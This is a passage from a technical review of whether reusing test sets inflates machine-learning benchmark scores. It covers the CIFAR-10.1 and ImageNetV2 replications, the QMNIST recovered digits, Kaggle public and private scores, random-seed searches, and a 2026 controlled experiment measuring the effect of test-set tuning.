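| ImageNet: AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 pp | 64 to 64 |

A straight line fits the accuracies well on both datasets:

CIFAR-10: new accuracy = 1.69 × old accuracy − 72.7%

ImageNet: new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2%

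The 95% interval for the slope is 1.63 to 1.76 on CIFAR-10 and 1.07 to 1.19 on ImageNet, so each percentage point gained on the old images came with a gain of more than one point on the new ones.

Networks several percentage points apart kept their ranking, but networks with similar accuracy sometimes swapped places. The basic ResNets with 32, 44, 56 and 110 layers scored 92.5%, 93.0%, 93.3% and 93.5% on the old CIFAR-10 images, and 84.9%, 84.2%, 85.0% and 85.2% on the new CIFAR-10.1 images, so the 44-layer network fell behind the 32-layer one. CIFAR-10.1 has only 2,000 images, which gives a standard error of 0.8 percentage points near 85% accuracy, too large to reliably order networks this close together. It therefore gives little evidence about choices among similar designs, which are the choices most exposed to selection bias.

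### What a slope above one can rule out

Suppose that a share α of every point of reported progress is inflation, so that only 1 − α of it is real. Suppose also that a point of real progress on the old population is worth β points on the new one. The slope of the line is then

β (1 − α).

If β is 1 and a third of the reported progress is inflation, the slope is 0.67. If researchers kept improving the old score without improving the networks at all, the line would be flat. Recht and colleagues saw the opposite pattern and concluded that the drops come mainly from the distribution gap.

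The weak point of this argument is β, which nobody can measure separately. There is also a good reason to expect it to be above one. Recht and colleagues sketch a model in which every image has a difficulty and every network a skill, and the probability of a correct answer is Φ(skill − difficulty), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the difficulties are normally distributed, the two accuracies are related by

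Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) = u Φ⁻¹(old accuracy) + v.

If the new images are harder by a constant amount and their difficulties have the same spread, u is 1 and every network's accuracy falls by the same amount on this transformed scale. In percentage points, a weak network then loses more than one close to 100%. For example, a drop of 0.45 on the transformed scale lowers 85.6% to 73.0% but 98.4% only to 95.5%.

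These figures almost exactly match the CIFAR-10 results, where all five models in the table lost between 0.44 and 0.48 on the transformed scale. A uniformly harder test set is therefore enough to produce the slope of 1.69, and a slope above one doesn't prove that adaptive overfitting is absent.

The constant loss is better evidence. Random features lost as much on this scale as the best network of 2018, which came after years of further competition on the same images. If that competition had inflated scores much further, the later network should have lost more.

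On ImageNet, the loss rises slightly, from 0.31 for AlexNet to 0.36 for PNASNet. If PNASNet had lost only as much as AlexNet, it would have scored about 1.5 pp higher on the new images. Test-set reuse could have contributed to this difference by slightly inflating PNASNet's original score, but a slightly wider spread of difficulty in the new images would have the same effect, and sampling error alone could produce most of the difference.

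Recht and colleagues acknowledge that neither version of the argument can rule out inflation that is equal for all networks. If any use of the test set raised every score by 1 pp, the line would sit 1 pp lower. Testing for this requires new data from exactly the same population as the old test set. The published networks were also tuned on the test set to different, mostly unrecorded degrees. Fregonara and colleagues note that no study of this kind isolated the case in which every compared model is tuned on the test set.

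### Other checks on the CIFAR-10 drop

A follow-up experiment by Recht and colleagues comes close to measuring the adaptivity gap directly. They divided the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images into five parts, set one aside as a test set, and trained on the other four and the official test images. They repeated this for each part and for three designs. Designs tuned to peculiarities of the official test images should do worse on other images from the same collection.

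| Design | Official test set | Average of the five held-out parts | CIFAR-10.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG, 15 layers | 93.6% | 93.8% | 84.9% |
| Wide ResNet, 28 layers | 95.7% | 96.3% | 89.7% |
| Shake-Shake with cutout | 97.1% | 97.3% | 93.0% |

All three designs did slightly better on the held-out parts. Allowing for sampling error, inflation of more than about 0.3 pp is unlikely for any of them. This evidence is imperfect because earlier researchers had used some training images as validation splits and may have tuned designs to those as well. But drops of 4 to 9 pp can't be mostly inflation if the same designs do no worse on fresh parts of the original collection.

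Recht and colleagues mostly found no explanation in their other checks. They tried 175 designs for one architecture, a VGG network, and even the one that scored best on the new images raised accuracy there only from 85.3% to 85.8%. Adding half of the new images to the training set raised accuracy on the other half from 84.9% to 85.1% in one trial and 85.4% in another. Networks trained to tell old test images from new ones were right at most 53.1% of the time, barely better than guessing, though they had only 3,200 images to learn from.

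Nine graduate students labelled the hardest 5% of each test set, the images that the fewest networks got right. On average, the students were 0.8 percentage points more accurate on the new images, which therefore seem harder for networks but not for people. Recht and colleagues suspect that small differences in how people chose the images caused the networks' drop in accuracy, but on CIFAR-10 the cause remains unclear.

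### Why ImageNetV2 is harder than ImageNet

On ImageNet, accuracy depends heavily on how the test pictures are chosen. Besides ImageNetV2, Recht and colleagues built two test sets from the same Flickr candidates. On the one made of the ten pictures per class that workers selected most often, average accuracy was 2.1 pp higher than on the original validation set. On the one sampled from pictures that at least 70% of workers had selected, it was 3.2 pp lower. On ImageNetV2, where selection frequencies were matched to those of the original validation set, it was 11.8 pp lower. This range of about 14 pp is as large as the accuracy range among all the convolutional networks they tested, apart from AlexNet and networks built to match it.

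Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, found a flaw in the matching. Each selection frequency is an estimate based on only about ten workers. ImageNet's creators had already filtered their images for quality, while most of the new Flickr candidates were poor matches for their class. If a Flickr candidate and an ImageNet image both have a measured frequency of 75%, the candidate's true frequency is probably lower, because it is more likely to be a mediocre picture that its workers overrated by chance.

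Engstrom and colleagues compare this to sorting a pile of rigged coins, which always land heads, from a pile of fair ones. If someone flips every coin ten times and keeps those that land heads every time, any fair coins they keep will look the same as the rigged ones, but about half of those fair coins' later flips will be tails. This is the same winner's curse, but it comes from selecting images instead of designs.

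In their simple model, the true frequencies follow a Beta(a + 1, b) distribution for ImageNet and Beta(a, b) for Flickr, and n workers judge each picture. The matched dataset is a mixture, with a share n/(n + a + b) distributed like ImageNet and the remaining (a + b)/(n + a + b) distributed like the unfiltered Flickr pool. With a = b = 2 and ten workers, 29% of the matched pictures in effect come from the unfiltered pool. Adding workers reduces this share but never to zero.

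To measure the effect on the real datasets, Engstrom and colleagues had 40 workers judge each picture. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for ImageNet and 80.7% for ImageNetV2, whereas ImageNetV2 was about 2 points ahead in the original measurements. Their workers were better screened, so the absolute figures can't be compared with the original ones. But they also found the bias in the original data. When they repeated the matching with five workers per picture instead of ten, the accuracy drop grew from 12% to 14%, as expected under this explanation.

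They then estimated how accurate the networks would be on ImageNetV2 if its true selection frequencies matched ImageNet's:

- Reweighting the pictures by the new measured frequencies reduced the average drop from 11.7 pp to 5.7 pp. Some bias remains, since 40 workers still give a noisy measurement.
- The jackknife, which estimates bias by leaving out one worker at a time, reduced the drop to 4.6 pp.
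- A statistical model of the true frequencies reduced it to 3.6 pp, with a margin of 1.5 pp.

About 70% of the drop is therefore an unintended result of how people built the new test set. Inflation from test-set reuse can account for at most the remaining 3.6 pp or so, and any other difference between the datasets would also contribute to that remainder. Engstrom and colleagues name two such differences that they did not model. Workers vary in how readily they select any picture, and the original images had to satisfy both the earlier and the later workers.

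The correction also weakens the slope argument, because it lowered the slope Engstrom and colleagues measured from 1.13 to 1.01 (±0.09). The corrected slope still shows no sign of diminishing returns, but the later networks no longer have a clear advantage. A slope of 0.92, the lower end of the interval, would mean that inflation grew by about 2 percentage points between AlexNet and PNASNet.

### Images with several correct labels

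Many ImageNet pictures show more than one object, such as a desk with a keyboard and a mouse, but the benchmark counts only one label as correct. In *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking*, Anzaku, Mousavi and colleagues (2024) rescored 315 networks. If a picture had k valid labels, they counted the network's top k guesses instead of only the first. This substantially reduced the accuracy gap between ImageNet and ImageNetV2, and they conclude that much of the reported drop comes from the scoring rule.

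The larger share of pictures with several valid labels in ImageNetV2 can't explain the whole drop. Anzaku and colleagues cite an earlier study of 1,000 pictures from each dataset, which found several valid labels in 30.0% of the ImageNet sample and 34.4% of the ImageNetV2 sample. Even if networks got all of the additional pictures wrong, accuracy would fall by only 4.4 percentage points. The samples are small, so the true difference could be several points larger or close to zero. This explanation probably overlaps with the one Engstrom and colleagues gave, because workers may be less likely to select a picture for one class when another object dominates it. Adding the two corrections together would therefore probably count part of the drop twice.

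In August 2026, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues published new labels for the original validation set in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*. They found that about 12% of the old labels are wrong, that 33.3% of the images have several valid labels, and that 3.8% contain no object from any ImageNet class. Ordinary supervised networks were up to 1.2% more accurate when scored on the new labels.

The new test set, ImageNetV2, also has wrong labels, although Recht and colleagues had checked it by hand. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, took the images that 66 networks all got wrong and compared their labels with an independent relabelling by people. The label was wrong for 67% of these images in ImageNetV2 and 61% in the original validation set. Such images make up only 3.8% of the original set, but they look most like evidence of networks failing on new data.

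None of these studies found adaptive overfitting on ImageNet. They reduce how much of the accuracy drop it could explain, but can't rule it out as a partial cause.

### The lost MNIST digits

MNIST allows a cleaner test because its 50,000 lost test digits came from the same process as the official 10,000, and no one had ever tuned a model on them. Recht and colleagues had no such data for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

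Yadav and Bottou worked out the original image processing from two vague paragraphs and an old piece of code. They kept adjusting their version until they could pair each reconstructed training digit with its original. Of the 60,000 training digits, 147 are shifted by one pixel, and the rest align exactly. As a further check, they trained LeNet-5, a small convolutional network from the 1990s. Its error was 0.82% on the official test digits and 0.81% on their reconstructions of the same digits. They named the full reconstruction QMNIST.

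On the 50,000 recovered digits, the LeNet-5 error was 1.08%. Every other method in their study also had a higher error on them.

| Method | Official 10,000 digits | Recovered 50,000 digits | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours, k = 3 | 2.95% | 3.19% | 0.24 pp |
| Support vector machine | 1.47% | 1.80% | 0.33 pp |
| Network with one hidden layer of 800 units | 1.61% | 2.02% | 0.41 pp |
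| LeNet-5 | 0.82% | 1.08% | 0.26 pp |
| ResNet, 18 layers | 0.41% | 0.51% | 0.10 pp |
| VGG, 11 layers | 0.37% | 0.53% | 0.16 pp |
| Combination of three modern networks | 0.24% | 0.32% | 0.08 pp |

For LeNet-5, the difference is about 2.3 standard errors, more than chance would usually produce for a single model chosen without the test set. The seven rows all use the same 10,000 digits, though, so they are not independent confirmations. If those digits happen to be a little easy, every method scores higher on them.

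The pattern in the table suggests that this is most of the explanation. The nearest-neighbour method labels a digit by a vote of the most similar training digits, and its main setting is the number of voters, k. With so little to tune, it should show almost no adaptive overfitting, yet its error rose by 0.24 pp. The modern networks had far more settings to tune, but their errors rose by fewer percentage points. Relative to their smaller errors, however, the rise was larger, about a third for the combined networks compared with a twelfth for nearest neighbours. Some inflation in the modern scores therefore remains possible.

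Neat handwriting probably doesn't make the official digits easier than the recovered 50,000, because nearly the same share of both sets is neat. In the official set, 48 Census Bureau employees wrote 4,999 of the digits neatly, and students wrote the rest. By the original recipe, employees also wrote about half of the recovered digits.

The 48 writers can therefore explain the difference only if they were unusually neat even for employees. If the students' digits are equally hard in both sets, the whole 0.26 pp difference for LeNet-5 comes from the employees' half, so the network would have to misclassify the other employees' digits about 0.5 pp more often than those of the 48. That is possible, since handwriting varies a lot between people and 48 is a small sample of writers. This variation also makes the usual margin of ± 0.2 pp too narrow, because that margin treats the 4,999 digits as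 independent draws. QMNIST records who wrote each digit, so anyone can compare the error rates of the two groups.

Even if test-set reuse caused the entire difference on the digits, it would have inflated accuracy by only 0.08 to 0.41 pp in a quarter of a century. For comparison, picking the best of 1,000 equally good designs with independent errors would inflate an accuracy of 99% by 0.32 pp.

Choices made on the official digits were still good on the recovered digits. The best k for nearest neighbours and the best values of the support vector machine's two settings were the same on both sets. Only the best hidden-layer size changed, among networks that performed almost equally well. VGG and ResNet swapped places, but their errors differ by only 0.04 pp on one set and 0.02 pp on the other. The model with the lowest official error also had the lowest error on the recovered digits. Yadav and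 Bottou credit this stability to comparing all the models on the same digits. They conclude that the decay of a reused test set is real but "far less severe than feared".

### Public and private scores on Kaggle

Kaggle, a website that hosts machine learning competitions, provides a similar test on many more datasets. Competitors receive the whole test set without labels and submit predictions for all of it. The server secretly divides the test set at random into a public part and a private part. During the competition, it shows each submission's score on the public part, which competitors can use to improve their models. The score on the private part stays hidden until the end and decides the winner.

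The division is random, so the distribution gap is normally zero and the public score minus the private score estimates the inflation. In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019) compared the two scores in 120 classification competitions with at least 1,000 submissions each, focusing on the 34 scored by accuracy.

In all but one of the 34, the submissions lay close to the line on which public and private accuracy are equal. The average difference between the two was mostly within 2 pp either way and was centred on zero. Five competitions had larger differences, with the public scores too high, and Roelofs and colleagues found a reason in each case:

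- In a competition on recognising floor surfaces from robot sensors, the organisers confirmed that the two parts were not a simple random division.
- In a competition on brain recordings, about 4,000 test examples came from only seven people.
- One competition had a public part of 90 examples, and two others had private parts of 209 and 100.

With 90 examples, an accuracy of 70% has a standard error of nearly 5 pp, so large gaps are expected even without overfitting. Small test sets are also easier to overfit, and in these cases it is hard to tell overfitting from sampling error. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 examples as a reasonable minimum to protect against adaptive overfitting.

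Averages over all submissions could hide inflation among the best ones, so Roelofs and colleagues also examined the top 10% by public score. In two of the four most popular accuracy competitions, these submissions still had nearly equal public and private scores. In the other two, the scores differed by about 1 percentage point. Public scores were too high in a competition on predicting insurance purchases, as expected from adaptive overfitting, but too low in one on speech recognition.

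Roelofs and colleagues also ran a stricter check of whether chance alone could produce gaps this large. For each submission, they kept the total number of mistakes fixed and calculated how often a random division of the test data would give a gap at least as large as the observed one. Small probabilities were more common than chance predicts, especially in the top 10% of submissions. This is a sign of mild overfitting, but the check assumes that submissions are independent, and many competitors use the same software and get similar results. With large test sets, even a tiny gap becomes statistically significant. Roelofs and colleagues conclude that some overfitting may have occurred but was too small to change the conclusions of the competitions.

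The Kaggle evidence covers many kinds of data and thousands of people, but it provides limited reassurance about published benchmarks. Kaggle competitors win by their private score, so they have a reason not to trust a lucky public score, while researchers publish the same score they used for selection. The most popular competitions also had large test sets. The one with the most submissions, 35,247, had 249,344 examples in the public part of its test set, so a single score has a standard error of at most 0.1 pp. In theory, picking the best of many submissions would inflate such a score by only a few tenths of a percentage point. The competition's result matches that prediction, but it doesn't show that a test set of 10,000 examples would have been as reliable.

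*Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) revisited the comparison with newer competitions. Public and private scores generally rose together during a competition, though with considerable variance, and some competitions had large gaps between the two scores.

### Looking for overfitting without new images

Werpachowski, György and Szepesvári (2019), in *Detecting Overfitting via Adversarial Examples*, tried to detect adaptive overfitting with the old test images alone. They used adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to make a network misclassify them. They made these by shifting images at most five pixels in each direction.

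The method starts with the test images that the network gets right. If shifting one of them makes the network misclassify it, the shifted copy on which the network is most confident in its wrong answer replaces the original. Images that the network already gets wrong stay as they are. The altered set contains far too many errors, so each misclassified image x receives a weight of

1 / (1 + n(x)),

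where n(x) is the number of neighbouring images that the procedure would turn into x. An image that two neighbours turn into, for example, is three times as common in the altered population as in the original one, so it counts for a third.

If the network is independent of the test images, the weighted and ordinary error rates both equal the true error rate on average. If the network has adapted to the test images, the ordinary error rate is too low, but the weighted one should be less affected because it partly depends on shifted images that played no role in the adaptation. A difference between the two that is too large for chance indicates overfitting. The method assumes that a shifted photograph is as likely to occur as the original, so it can't be used on MNIST and CIFAR-10, where the objects are centred.

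As a check, Werpachowski and colleagues applied the method to the 1.27 million ImageNet training images, which a network does fit. It detected this with a confidence of 99.9994%, but found no sign of fitting to the test images. For a VGG network, the p-value on the test images, meaning the probability of a difference at least this large if the network were independent of the images, was 0.96. Combining 120 separate training runs of a 50-layer ResNet gave a p-value of 1.

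These results agree with the evidence from new test sets but add little to it. Werpachowski and colleagues also ran the method on samples of the training images about as large as the test set, and it detected no overfitting there either, although the network had learned its weights from those images. A method that misses such strong overfitting at this sample size would almost certainly miss the much weaker effect of choosing a design by its test score.

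## How much does tuning on the test set add when it is measured under control?

Published scores can't show how much tuning on the test set adds, because few researchers report how often they checked results on the test images. Someone who trains all the candidates can measure it by picking one winner on validation data and another on test data. Fregonara and colleagues did this in October 2026 with 36,000 trained models. On average, tuning on the test set raised the score of every architecture they tried. The gain was about 0.1 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 0.6 to 1.8 percentage points on four benchmarks with fewer than 2,000 test examples.

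### Two winners from the same candidates

The experiment covers two image benchmarks, CIFAR-10 and MNIST-1D, and three language tasks from GLUE, a standard suite. MNIST-1D is a variant of MNIST that replaces the pictures with one-dimensional signals. In the language tasks, the model decides whether one sentence follows from another (RTE), whether two sentences mean the same (MRPC), or whether a sentence is grammatical (CoLA). Fregonara and colleagues used eight models for each benchmark, training the image models from scratch and fine-tuning pretrained models for the language tasks.

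They ran the following procedure 30 times for each model.

1. Put all the labelled examples in one pool and draw a training set as large as the pool, with replacement. Some examples come up repeatedly and about 37% never come up. Divide these at random into a validation half and a test half.
2. Draw 30 settings at random. On CIFAR-10, a setting consists of a learning rate, a weight decay, a momentum, a number of training steps and a random seed, which determines the starting weights.
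3. Train a network with each setting and score it on both halves.
4. Find the network with the highest validation score and the network with the highest test score. Subtract the validation winner's test score from the test winner's.

The test winner's test score can't be lower than the validation winner's, because it is the highest of all 30 networks. The validation winner's test score is unbiased, because the test half had no influence on that choice. The two winners also have the same true accuracy on average, because the halves are random and equal in size. The average difference between their test scores therefore equals the average inflation of the test winner's score.

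Tuning on the test set often added nothing. The winners on the two halves had equal test scores in 48% of the CIFAR-10 runs and 41% of the MNIST-1D runs, nearly always because the same network had won on both. On MRPC, the scores were equal in only 13% of runs.

### The size of the inflation

The last column of the table gives m_k σ, the expected inflation for 30 equally accurate designs with independent errors, at each benchmark's average accuracy.

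| Benchmark | Test examples per run | Inflation, lowest to highest model | Average inflation | Equal designs, independent errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-1D | 736 | 0.72 to 1.56 pp | 1.13 pp | 3.7 pp |
| CIFAR-10 | 11,040 | 0.08 to 0.18 pp | 0.12 pp | 0.47 pp |
| RTE | 509 | 1.26 to 2.81 pp | 1.80 pp | 4.2 pp |
| MRPC | 750 | 0.99 to 1.58 pp | 1.28 pp | 2.7 pp |
| CoLA | 1,763 | 0.20 to 0.85 pp | 0.62 pp | 1.8 pp |

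The measured inflation is between a quarter and a half of the figure in the last column. This is expected because the 30 networks share their test examples and some settings are much better than others. The formula still predicts the differences between benchmarks fairly well. The standard error of a score is about eight times as large on MNIST-1D as on CIFAR-10, and the inflation is about nine times as large.

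Test-tuning gained only a small part of the accuracy available from the test examples. It closed at most 9.6% of the gap between the validation-tuned score and the near-perfect score from training directly on the test half. On CIFAR-10, it closed at most 2.4%.

They also scored the CIFAR-10 winners on CIFAR-10.1, the 2,000 newer photographs that Recht and colleagues collected. Averaged over the eight architectures, the validation winners got 86.16% right and the test winners 86.12%. The test winners' 0.12 pp advantage on the test half had disappeared, as it should if it was all inflation. When Fregonara and colleagues instead picked the network with the highest CIFAR-10.1 score, they got 86.55%. This gain of about 0.4 pp is larger than the gain on the test half because CIFAR-10.1 is much smaller.

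Fregonara and colleagues compare the inflation with run-to-run variation, measured as the standard deviation of a model's validation-tuned accuracy over its 30 runs. The average inflation was smaller than this standard deviation in 35 of the 40 combinations of model and benchmark, and about half its size on the image benchmarks. The exceptions were four models on MRPC and one, DistilBERT, on RTE.

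This comparison makes the inflation look less harmful than it is. On CIFAR-10 the run-to-run standard deviation is 0.21 to 0.29 pp, and drawing 11,040 test images at random is enough to produce a standard deviation of about 0.23 pp. Researchers who use the official test set all score on the same images, so much of that variation cancels when they compare two networks. Inflation cancels only if it is equal for both networks. Averaging over repeated experiments also reduces run-to-run variation but not inflation.

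### What the random seed can yield

Researchers can gain accuracy by choosing a seed, without changing anything else in the design. Picard (2021), in *torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need*, trained a nine-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 with 10,000 different seeds, at 30 seconds per network. He trained another 500 networks for twice as long. On ImageNet, where training from scratch would have taken too much computation, he fine-tuned three pretrained networks with 50 seeds each. The last column gives the best score that the expected-maximum formula predicts from the mean and standard deviation.

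| Network | Seeds | Mean | Standard deviation | Lowest | Highest | Predicted highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, short training | 10,000 | 90.02% | 0.23 pp | 89.01% | 90.83% | 90.91% |
| CIFAR-10, longer training | 500 | 90.70% | 0.20 pp | 90.14% | 91.41% | 91.31% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 50 | 75.48% | 0.10 pp | 75.25% | 75.69% | 75.70% |
| ImageNet, self-supervised ResNet-50 | 50 | 75.15% | 0.08 pp | 74.98% | 75.35% | 75.33% |
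| ImageNet, self-supervised vision transformer | 50 | 76.83% | 0.11 pp | 76.63% | 77.09% | 77.08% |

The best and worst of the 10,000 seeds differ by 1.82 pp, which Picard says would often count as an argument for publication. Even among only 30 seeds, the best is on average 0.47 pp above the mean, given a standard deviation of 0.23 pp.

Picard points out that researchers may search over seeds without meaning to. Each time they adjust a network and train it again, they also draw new random numbers, so a change that does nothing can still appear to help. He concludes that many published results are probably overstated, though he doesn't doubt that the methods work.

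He compared all the seeds on the same images he used to report their scores, so the experiment can't show how much of a lucky seed's lead would carry over to new images. His CIFAR-10 networks were also well below the best accuracy of the time. But the variation between seeds didn't shrink once the networks had converged, and the ImageNet figures probably understate that variation, because all the runs of a network started from the same pretrained weights.

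Fregonara and colleagues estimated how much each setting contributed to the inflation. The seed accounted for 16% on CIFAR-10 and 28% on MNIST-1D, and the learning rate for about 30% on both.

Bethard (2022), in *We need to talk about random seeds*, argues that the random seed should be tuned like a learning rate, particularly for pretrained language models, which are sensitive to it. Tuning it on validation data does not bias the reported score. Bethard objects to comparing methods by score distributions in which only the seed varies, and to fixing one seed for replicability. More than half of the 85 language-processing papers he examined used seeds in a way he considers risky.

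### Rankings when one model or every model is test-tuned

Fregonara and colleagues ranked the eight models on each benchmark by their average validation-tuned accuracy. They then test-tuned one model at a time while its rivals kept their validation-tuned scores, and counted how many models gained a place. Separately, they test-tuned all eight. The last two columns give the number of the 28 pairs of models that changed order in a single run, rather than in the average over all 30 runs.

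| Benchmark | Models that overtake a rival if only they are test-tuned | Models that overtake a rival if all are test-tuned | Pairs reordered in one run by test-tuning all models | Pairs reordered between two validation-tuned runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-1D | 3 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2.1 | 5.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 1.0 | 2.5 |
| RTE | 5 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2.5 | 5.2 |
| MRPC | 5 of 8 | 1 of 8 | 3.6 | 7.2 |
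| CoLA | 4 of 8 | 1 of 8 | 2.0 | 4.0 |

A model tuned on the test set overtakes a rival in 18 of 40 cases if it is the only one tuned that way, but in only 2 of 40 if all the models are. With all of them tuned, the best model also stays the same on every benchmark. In those 2 cases, the models were adjacent in the ranking and nearly tied, 0.30 percentage points apart on MRPC and 0.14 on CoLA.

Tuning on the test set inflates the models' scores by similar amounts, so their ranking changes little. The swap on CoLA was between neighbours whose inflation differed, at 0.69 pp for DistilBERT and 0.20 pp for XLNet. On four of the five benchmarks, the less accurate models gained slightly more, which narrowed the gaps between models.

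The CIFAR-10 row is weak evidence, as Fregonara and colleagues acknowledge. Neighbouring architectures in that row are usually 0.13 to 0.76 percentage points apart, and only one pair is closer together than the inflation from test-tuning. Test-tuning could therefore hardly have changed the ranking, even if it had favoured some architectures over others.

The averages over 30 runs are also more stable than the results in a typical paper, which usually come from one split and one search. In a single run, tuning every model on the test set changed the order of one to four of the 28 model pairs. Drawing a new split and new settings changed the order of about twice as many, so relying on a single run is a larger problem than test-tuning.

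### The case for comparing test-tuned scores with each other

Fregonara and colleagues draw two conclusions from these results. First, the many published test-tuned scores still have value, provided that readers compare them only with other test-tuned scores. Second, researchers who tune properly on validation data are at a disadvantage when they have to compare their method with test-tuned results from the literature. On the evidence above, that disadvantage is about 0.1 pp on CIFAR-10 and more than 1 pp on a small benchmark. The comparison would be fair if these researchers were allowed to test-tune and said so openly.

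Fregonara and colleagues add that they don't want to make test-tuning normal. Their position has also become more cautious. In an earlier version, Fregonara's master's thesis of June 2026, which covered only the image benchmarks, they concluded that consistent test-tuning "does not invalidate" benchmarks. In the October paper, which adds the language tasks, they write that it "may not".

Evidence from another field supports their warning about mixed comparisons. In *An End-User Audit of Reproducibility, Data Leakage, and Overfitting*, Koleiev, Stratiichuk and colleagues (2026) examined 22 public leaderboards for models that predict how drugs behave in the body. The test data are public, so anyone can tune on them. They built two versions of their own models, one tuned by cross-validation on the training data and the other deliberately tuned on the test data. The test-tuned versions scored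 substantially better and ranked higher.

The argument for comparing test-tuned scores with each other assumes that every model was tuned equally. In the experiment, every model was tried with 30 random settings from a sensible range. In the literature, one group may try ten settings and another a thousand, and neither may report how many. If inflation grows with the number of settings as the expected maximum does, going from 30 settings to 1,000 would add about 0.07 pp on CIFAR-10 and about 1.1 pp on RTE. Unequal search therefore adds little inflation on a test set of 10,000 images, but it can easily reorder models on one of 500 examples.

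The range of settings searched matters as well as their number. According to *Hyperparameter Optimization Is Deceiving Us, and How to Stop It* (2021), a search over one range can show that algorithm J beats algorithm K, and a search over another can show the opposite. This can happen with either kind of tuning, but a reader who sees two scores labeled only "test-tuned" may assume they are comparable.

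In at least one field, widespread reporting of test-tuned scores did mislead people about progress. Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2020), in *A Metric Learning Reality Check*, studied metric learning, which trains networks to place similar images close together so that a program can search for them. Most researchers in the field used no validation set. They checked test accuracy at intervals during training and reported the best value, and they often claimed to have more than doubled the accuracy of decade-old methods. When Musgrave and colleagues tuned the methods by cross-validation under equal conditions, most performed about the same.

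Test-tuning was only one of the causes. Some papers compared a new method on a strong network with old methods on a weaker one. On a set of bird photographs, ResNet-50 found a correct match for 48.7% of the images before any metric learning, compared with 41.1% for GoogLeNet, the network behind the rival results. Even when all the scores are test-tuned, a comparison isn't fair if other conditions differ.

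A researcher who has trained 30 networks can also avoid the dilemma by scoring them all on both validation and test data, as Fregonara and colleagues did. This takes almost no extra computation. The researcher can then compare the test-tuned score with other test-tuned scores and report the validation-tuned score as the estimate of accuracy.

### Bias that differs between methods

The strongest evidence against treating all test-tuned scores as equally biased comes from an older paper, Cawley and Talbot's *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation* (2010). It used 13 small datasets with 140 to 1,300 training examples each. Most came with 100 ready-made random splits into training and test data, and two came with 20. The main classifier was kernel ridge regression, which labels a new example by its similarity to the training examples. Its two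 settings are the regularisation strength and a width that determines how quickly similarity falls with distance.

Cawley and Talbot first showed that tuning can overfit even when the test data are untouched. They compared the standard classifier with a flexible version that has a separate width for each input feature. The flexible version had a significantly higher test error on most of the datasets and a significantly lower one on only one, even though it can reproduce the standard version exactly and so can't be worse with ideal settings. On a heart-disease dataset its error was 22.8%, against 16.7% for the standard version, although it had looked better during tuning. This 6 pp regret comes from fitting 13 widths to the chance features of 170 examples.

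Cawley and Talbot then measured the selection bias in two common ways of reporting results. In one, the researcher tunes once on all the data, then fixes the settings and estimates the error by cross-validation. Compared with tuning afresh in every fold, this made the error look too low on all 13 datasets, by 0.02 to 1.19 percentage points (pp), although there were only two settings to tune. The largest bias was on a breast-cancer dataset, where three different, properly tuned classifiers were only 0.22 pp apart.

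The other practice was to tune on the first five divisions of a dataset and use the median settings for all 100. Cawley and Talbot compared three classifiers that had almost identical average ranks under fair tuning. When they applied this practice to kernel ridge regression alone, it ranked significantly better than the other two. Fregonara and colleagues found the same unfairness when they tuned one model on the test set.

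Applying the median practice to every classifier didn't make the comparison fair. On the heart-disease data, it lowered the measured error of kernel ridge regression by 1.01 pp and that of a Gaussian process classifier by 0.27 pp. The bias was significantly larger for kernel ridge regression on five of the 13 datasets. Cawley and Talbot also deliberately made the tuning of kernel ridge regression noisier. It then performed badly under fair evaluation, but the median practice hid this, so the method with the least reliable tuning gained the most.

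Part of that bias arises without any reuse of test data, since Cawley and Talbot also found it on artificial data, where no test example was used in tuning. Taking the median of five settings makes the tuning less noisy, which improves the classifier most where the noise was worst. Their finding of unequal bias therefore doesn't apply directly to procedure A.

Cawley and Talbot compared classifiers tuned by different methods, while Fregonara and colleagues gave every model the same random search and the same number of examples. Equal inflation across models is plausible in the second setup, but less so on a leaderboard where every entry has its own tuning method.

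### Limits of the 2026 experiment

Random search ignores earlier scores, while people tuning by hand and Bayesian optimisation use them to choose what to try next. *Overfitting in Combined Algorithm Selection and Hyperparameter Optimization*, by Schröder, Baratchi and van Rijn, compared the two automated methods on 64 tabular datasets. It repeated each search 100 times, with 250 settings per search, and measured how far the winning setting's validation score exceeded its score on separate test data.

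On one large dataset, Bayesian optimisation overfitted 1.1 times as much as random search with 100 validation examples and 3.3 times as much with 5,000, because more data reduced the inflation faster under random search. If the same held for CIFAR-10, a guided search could inflate scores by several tenths of a percentage point instead of 0.12 pp. That is a guess from tabular data. Schröder and colleagues also found that Bayesian optimisation produced better models despite overfitting more.

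Each search also tried only thirty settings. Fregonara and colleagues repeated the experiment for one MNIST-1D network with 100 settings and 10,000 examples each for training, validation and testing. The inflation remained small compared with run-to-run variation, but a test of one network can't show whether rankings are affected.

*JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026), on training agents for control tasks, reports searches of 200 trials per algorithm. Most of the improvement in the best score came within 25 to 50 trials, but the ranking of the algorithms took longer to get close to its final order. A ranking after 30 trials may therefore partly reflect which models the search happened to find good settings for early.

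The splits also differ from those of a real benchmark. Because the training sets are drawn with replacement, each contains only about 63% of the pool. Each run also has new test examples, whereas on a fixed benchmark one lucky set of test images affects every paper for years. The test sets for the language tasks are small, so the inflation there is larger than it would be on a big benchmark.

The paired design also leaves out a practical advantage of test-tuning, because both winners train on the same data. On the official CIFAR-10 split, a researcher who tunes on the test images can train on all 50,000 training images, while one who holds out 5,000 for validation trains on 45,000. Unless the second researcher retrains the winner on all 50,000, the test-tuned network is ahead by more than its inflation, because it also trained on more images.

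### When tuning makes the choice worse

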